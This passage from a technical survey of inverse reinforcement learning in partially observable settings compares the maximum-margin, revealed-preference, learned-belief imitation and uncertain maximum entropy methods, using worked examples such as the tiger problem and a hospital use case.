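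| Heaven/Hell | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ (infeasible) | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ (infeasible) | 3,260 (6.2 s) |
| Rock Sample | 32,768 (78 s) | 2,048 (19 s) | 634 (3.8 s) |

The inequalities are necessary for optimality but not sufficient. Suppose the two-door controller has a single memory state, "open the left door". The alternatives can use only that memory state, so they include listening and then opening the left door whatever the sound was, but not listening and then choosing a door based on the sound, because no memory state opens the right door. With the true weights of −0.5, 2 and −4, the controller satisfies every inequality, even though it earns −1 on average and the optimal policy earns 0.6.

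### The maximum-margin objective

Many rewards satisfy the inequalities. Choi and Kim choose the one that makes the controller look as superior as possible. Let $V_r(n,b)$ be the controller's value under reward $r$ in memory state $n$ at belief $b$, and $V_r(p,b)$ the value of an alternative $p$. The learner solves

$$\max_r\;\sum_{n,b,p}\big[V_r(n,b)-V_r(p,b)\big]-\lambda\sum_{s,a}|r(s,a)|,$$

subject to the inequalities and a limit on the size of each reward. The differences in brackets are the margins. The penalty $\lambda$ favours rewards that are zero for most states and actions. The whole problem is a linear program, and the learner never has to solve a POMDP.

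On four of the five problems, the optimal policy for the inferred reward earned as much true reward as the demonstrator. On Rock Sample, where a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect, it earned 13.42 less than the demonstrator, which earned 21.11. The demonstrator's policy was also optimal for that inferred reward, so the inequalities held and the error came from the objective used to choose the reward.

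Even a reward that passes this test can misdescribe the goal. In Heaven/Hell, one of two places is heaven, the other is hell, and a priest elsewhere reveals which is which. The true reward is +1 for heaven and −1 for hell. The inferred reward gives +1 for moves along the demonstrator's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. Choi and Kim remark that it describes the behaviour exactly, but it makes visiting the priest rewarding in itself. If a sign at the entrance showed where heaven was, someone with the true reward would skip the priest, while someone with the inferred reward would have no reason to. The two-door learner likewise mistook a means of getting information for an end.

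Choi and Kim have a good reason to score policies instead of comparing rewards directly. In the tiger problem, changing the reward for the safe door from 10 to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Changing the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 is a smaller error, but the resulting optimal policy earns only 1.02 instead of 1.93. However, their score measures success in the original problem, and people often want to use a reward in a different one.

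### Maximum margins from recorded runs

When the learner has recorded runs instead of a controller, Choi and Kim compute the beliefs from the logged actions and observations, as in the soft fitting loop. They then find weights under which the recorded runs score higher than every policy found so far, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list, and repeat.

Choi and Kim compare the recorded runs with the policies in three ways. The first compares values at all the recorded beliefs and needs a linear program. The second compares feature expectations and needs a quadratically constrained program. The third approximates the second with simple projections. With 2,000 recorded runs, the two versions based on feature expectations matched the demonstrator on every problem except Rock Sample, where they came close. With 1,024 features on Rock Sample, they earned 17.83 and 19.05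 out of a possible 21.11, while the version based on values earned −26.42. Choi and Kim explain that quite different weights can produce nearly the same values, so a small difference in value is poor evidence that the weights are right.

The Rock Sample runs with 1,024 features took about four to nine hours. On average, solving POMDPs took 79 percent of the computing time in these experiments. So when the data are recorded trajectories, assuming optimality does not avoid the main computational burden of the soft model. It does let the learner use an ordinary POMDP solver, and there are many good ones.

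### What one mistake does to an optimal demonstrator

In the 100 runs used earlier to illustrate the fitting loop, the demonstrator listened 72 times and trusted the sound in 71 of them. An exactly optimal demonstrator chooses different actions in the same situation only if they are equally good. If this demonstrator is optimal, the one time it ignored the sound implies that it does not care which door it opens. Since it listened in some runs and not in others, listening must then be worth nothing as well. The only rewards consistent with these runs therefore make every action equally good.

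The trajectory versions avoid this collapse by working with averages, but the result is not much better. Suppose the first guess at the weights makes it optimal to open a door at once. The average counts of that policy are 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for listening, the safe door and the tiger's door, while the record has 0.720, 0.745 and 0.255. The weights of unit length that best separate the two point along the difference:

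$$\frac{(0.720,\;0.245,\;-0.245)}{0.799}=(0.90,\;0.31,\;-0.31).$$

The optimal policy for these weights always listens and then acts on the sound. No other optimal policy has averages closer to those in the record, so the algorithm returns these weights. They imply the right policy, but they give listening a positive reward larger than the difference in reward between the two doors. The soft model's estimates from the same record were close to the true values of −0.5 for listening and 6 for that difference.

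The soft model does better because it learns from how often each mistake occurs. The demonstrator skipped the sound 28 times and ignored it once, and from these counts the learner can infer how much reward each mistake loses. A maximum-margin learner can only look for the policy closest to the demonstrated behavior. Abbeel and Ng's method can match the averages of imperfect demonstrations by mixing several policies, but Choi and Kim point out that this gives no way to recover a reward for the mixture. Maximum causal entropy instead produces a single random policy derived from a single reward.

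This advantage depends on mistakes that follow the soft pattern, so it disappears when there are no mistakes. A hand-written dialogue controller always does the same thing in the same situation, so the size of the soft weights depends on the learner's penalty. In that case, the linear program needs less computation, and its assumption of consistent choices is correct.

### Testing for optimality without a sensor model

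Economists who use the *revealed preference* approach first test whether a person's choices are consistent with maximising anything, and only then ask what. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) applies this approach to stopping problems, in which a demonstrator gathers evidence about a fixed hidden state and then makes a final choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives a fuller treatment.

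The learner is given the true state and the final action in each run, but not what the demonstrator observed or how accurate the demonstrator's senses are. It therefore needs records from at least two settings in which the stakes differ but the senses and the penalty for using them stay the same. With only one setting, the learner could explain any level of attention by choosing a suitable penalty.

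Let $p_m(x,a)$ be the frequency of true state $x$ together with final action $a$ in setting $m$. The unknowns are the reward $r_m(x,a)$ in each setting and the expected cost $z_m$ of the evidence gathered there. The first condition is that the demonstrator could not have gained by systematically replacing one final action with another:

$$\sum_x p_m(x,a)\,\big[r_m(x,a)-r_m(x,a')\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for all }a,a'.$$

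The second is that it could not have gained by gathering evidence in setting $m$ the way it did in setting $l$:

$$\sum_{x,a}p_m(x,a)\,r_m(x,a)-z_m\;\ge\;\sum_a\max_{a'}\sum_x p_l(x,a)\,r_m(x,a')-z_l.$$

If no rewards and costs satisfy both conditions, the demonstrator was not optimal. Otherwise every solution explains the data equally well, and the method returns all of them. With two states, two final actions and two settings, there are 10 unknowns and 6 inequalities, which a computer solves almost instantly. The method doesn't require solving a POMDP, because it uses the demonstrator's choices in the other settings as the alternatives.

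The two-door problem shows how much this can reveal. Let the demonstrator listen as often as it likes, at a cost of 1 per sound. In a low-stakes setting it listens once and finds the safe door 85 percent of the time. In a high-stakes setting it listens until one side is two sounds ahead, which takes 2.68 sounds on average, and finds the safe door 97 percent of the time. The learner knows these rates and the average number of sounds, but nothing about what the sounds were. Write $D_1$ and $D_2$ for the differences between the door rewards in the two settings. The second condition becomes

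$$0.12\,D_1\;\le\;1.68\;\le\;0.12\,D_2,$$

so the low stake is worth at most about 14 sounds and the high stake at least about 14. Had the demonstrator listened longer in the second setting and found the safe door less often than in the first, no stakes could have explained it and the test would have failed.

A learner who knew that each sound is right 85 percent of the time could bound the stakes more tightly. It could work out that someone with a stake below 2.9 would not listen at all, and that someone with a stake above 63 would wait for a lead of three sounds. The low stake would then lie between 2.9 and 14, and the high stake between 14 and 63. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy call their conditions necessary and sufficient, in contrast to those of Choi and Kim. This is correct given what their learner knows, but the conditions compare the demonstrator only with itself, and narrowing the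 answer requires more settings.

A stopping problem fits this one-step test because the demonstrator decides how many observations to gather but cannot change their probabilities. One can treat the whole sequence of sounds as a single large observation, with the total penalty for listening as the penalty for that observation. Krishnamurthy works through choosing between two hypotheses, searching for a stationary object, and detecting a change as soon as possible. This argument does not cover a mechanic who repairs parts between tests, because the repairs change the hidden state.

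For hypothesis testing, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also pick a single estimate from the set by maximising a margin. They report that this estimate recovers the costs of wrong decisions with up to 95 percent accuracy. The basic theory assumes unlimited data, but they also bound the probability of a wrong verdict from a finite sample.

Passing the test can mean little, because constant rewards and free information always satisfy the inequalities. Krishnamurthy therefore requires the inequalities to hold by a margin. He also warns that the test becomes less specific when both the rewards and the cost of information are unknown. In the example, the learner got useful bounds because it could count the sounds. The test may also miss random choices, because poor evidence could explain the resulting errors.

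### Copying behaviour with learned beliefs

All the methods so far need a list of possible hidden states. Nobody can write down a usable list for a walking robot with dozens of joints, let alone update a belief over it. *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) replaces the belief with the output of a neural network that reads the history one step at a time and keeps a summary of 256 numbers.

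Gangwani and colleagues build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. In GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from an imitator's, and the imitator earns a reward for behaving like the demonstrator. Gangwani and colleagues give the classifier pairs of a belief summary and an action. They train the summary together with the imitator and the classifier, so that the summary keeps the information that matters for the task.

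The network could give the same summary for every history, which would leave the classifier with much less information and make the imitator look better than it is. To prevent this, Gangwani and colleagues also train the network to predict later observations, reconstruct earlier ones and infer the actions in between, both one and five steps away.

The new method was tested on six simulated walking and balancing tasks, with all velocities removed from the observations. Each imitator was trained with 50 demonstrations and 10 million simulated steps. On a one-legged hopper, plain GAIL scored 157, the new method 2,665 and the demonstrator about 3,200. On a humanoid, plain GAIL scored 1,686, the new method 4,382 and the demonstrator about 4,800.

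The fairer comparison is with versions of GAIL that also have memory. Gangwani and colleagues emphasise that their method scored 1.6 times as high as one of these on the humanoid task. But another scored 3,829, so the gain over the better of the two was 14 percent. These tasks also have only a mild form of hidden state, since one can estimate velocities from successive positions. Unlike the two-door demonstrator, the robot doesn't have to give anything up to get information.

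The important limitation for reward inference is that the classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator from the imitator, rather than learning the demonstrator's reward. If $D$ is the probability it gives to "demonstrator", the imitator's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. Once the imitation is perfect, the best classifier does no better than chance, so $D=0.5$ and every belief and action gets the same reward of 0.69. The reward depends on how the imitator currently differs from the demonstrator, so it gives no guidance once they match. Gangwani and colleagues note that GAIL gives up learning the optimal cost function in exchange for tractability. If the tiger moved or the sound became less reliable, one would need new demonstrations.

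*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) puts a planner inside the imitator. The planner predicts where each sequence of actions would lead and scores it with a cost, which should make what the imitator learns easier to reuse. Complete observation histories would soon become intractable, so the demonstrations consist of states that the agent has estimated from its observations. The planner predicts forward from one estimated state with a deterministic model. This kind of planning does not reward gathering information, so it would not explain why anyone listens at the two doors unless the estimated state included a measure of uncertainty.

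### When the noise is on the learner's side

Other work assumes that the demonstrator sees the full state and only the learner's observations are incomplete. Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022) also call this partial observability in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, but the noise enters after the demonstrator has acted, so it cannot explain the demonstrator's choices.

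Suppose a demonstrator who can see the tiger opens the safe door 95 percent of the time, and the learner's camera misreads which door it was in 20 percent of runs. The camera then shows the safe door in

$$0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.2=0.77$$

of the runs. A learner who takes the camera at its word estimates the difference between the door rewards at $\log(0.77/0.23)\approx1.2$, when it is really $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$. Collecting more video does not help.

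Bogert and colleagues change the recorded side of the feature constraint. Let $X$ be a complete run of states and actions and $\omega$ the learner's signals about it. They require

$$\sum_X P(X)\,\phi(X)=\sum_\omega P_{\text{record}}(\omega)\sum_X P(X\mid\omega)\,\phi(X).$$

The probability $P(X\mid\omega)$ depends on how the demonstrator tends to behave, which the learner is trying to find out. The unknown model thus appears on both sides, and the problem is no longer convex. Bogert and colleagues solve it approximately by expectation-maximisation, using the current model to estimate the right-hand side and then fitting an ordinary maximum entropy model to the result. In the camera example, the estimated share of safe doors starts at a guess of 50 percent, rises to 66 percent after one round and 76 percent after two, and eventually reaches 95 percent.

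In Bogert and colleagues' experiment, a fugitive moves among 11 places towards a safe house while a radio tower picks up signals from a hidden tracker. The signals become less accurate with distance, and a mountain range blocks many of them. They compared their method with one that replaced each signal with the most likely place, one that dropped the missed signals, and one that filled in only the missed signals. The other methods soon stopped improving as the number of recorded trajectories grew, and only the new method learned accurately at both low and high noise. However, it had the true dynamics and noise model, and they leave estimating these to future work.

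Shahryari and Doshi's earlier version, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, concerns a robot hiding from a patrol that it can often hear but not see. They maximise the joint entropy of the runs and the learner's signals, and they point out that the number of possible runs behind each recording grows exponentially with its length. Bogert and colleagues object that the joint-entropy model is hard to interpret. They leave the signals out of the entropy because the signals describe the recording equipment, not the demonstrator. *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2023) later derived the idea from communication over a noisy channel and gave a solution that replaces the two nested problems with one.

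The method could be combined with causal entropy over observations, for a demonstrator who cannot see the state and a learner who cannot see the demonstrator clearly. Let $\omega_t$ be the learner's signal about the state and action at step $t$. The learner has to keep track of the true state $s$ and the demonstrator's belief $b$ together. If $\alpha_t(s,b)$ is the probability of that pair and of all earlier signals, then

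$$\alpha_{t+1}(s',b')=\sum_{s,b,a}\alpha_t(s,b)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid b)\,P(\omega_t\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\!\!\sum_{o:\;b^{a,o}=b'}\!\!P(o\mid s',a).$$

The demonstrator's observations $o$ affect its belief and therefore its next action, while the learner's signals $\omega$ only affect how likely each possible sequence of events is. Combining this forward pass with a similar backward pass through the run gives the probability of every belief and action at every step. The learner uses these probabilities to average the features, runs the soft fitting loop, and repeats the process.

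Each round of expectation-maximisation would then include a complete fit of the hidden-state model, which is already slow. The learner would also need to know how often its own sensors err, or it could mistake their errors for the demonstrator's. If the two-door demonstrator finds the safe door in 84 percent of the runs in which it listens, a camera that misreads 20 percent of the doors would show it succeeding in 70 percent of those runs. A perfect camera would show the same figure if the demonstrator trusted the sound just as often but heard correctly only 71 percent of the time.

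### Which method suits which data

| Method | Assumed demonstrator | What the learner needs | Result | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy (Ziebart and colleagues) | Acts on its history, with fewer costly mistakes than cheap ones | Its observations and actions, the dynamics and the sensor model | A reward and a random policy | A soft POMDP solution per weight update |
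| Maximum margin (Choi and Kim) | Exactly optimal | The same, with a controller or recorded runs | One of many possible rewards | A linear program for a controller; a POMDP solution per round for runs |
| Revealed preference (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy) | Gathers evidence optimally, then stops | True states and final actions in two or more settings | A set of rewards, or a verdict of not optimal | A set of convex inequalities |
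| Learned beliefs (Gangwani and colleagues) | Behaves in a way worth copying | Its observations and actions, and somewhere to practise | A policy | Millions of practice steps |
| Uncertain maximum entropy (Bogert and colleagues) | Sees the state, with soft choices | Noisy signals about states and actions, the dynamics and the noise model | A reward and a random policy | Repeated fits of a fully observed model |

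Suppose a hospital wants to know what its doctors are trying to achieve when they order tests and choose treatments. If the doctors always follow a written protocol, the protocol is a finite-state controller, and Choi and Kim's linear program is the natural choice. The hospital should distrust a result in which ordering a test appears valuable for its own sake.

If the doctors use their judgement and the records contain every test result they saw, maximum causal entropy makes the best use of the data, but it needs a good model of the disease. The finite-memory solver of Djeumou and colleagues gives an approximation when that model is too large to solve over beliefs. If the doctors work from outdated ideas about the disease, inverse rational control can estimate those ideas along with the reward, provided the cases vary enough.

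If a hospital has only the number of tests, the final diagnosis and a pathologist's later verdict, it can use revealed preference to check whether the doctors' effort was consistent with the stakes. This requires that the same doctors used the same tests for conditions of different seriousness. The method would also give ranges for how much a wrong diagnosis mattered to the doctors. A hospital that has a realistic simulator and only wants software to act as its doctors do could use imitation with learned beliefs, but it would not find out why the doctors act that way.

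Medical records often omit something the doctors saw. Benac and colleagues check how serious this could be by assuming that the doctors chose well. They first fit one reward to all patients with a version of maximum causal entropy. They then hold that reward fixed and look for the smallest patient-specific adjustments that make the recorded treatments look nearly optimal. In the earlier blood pressure example, the shared reward favours treatment B by 1.1, so every patient who received A needs an adjustment of more than 1.1 before A looks better. The hospital cannot tell from the adjustments that blood pressure was the missing variable, but if many patients need large ones, it should find out what its records omit before trusting a reward from any of these methods.
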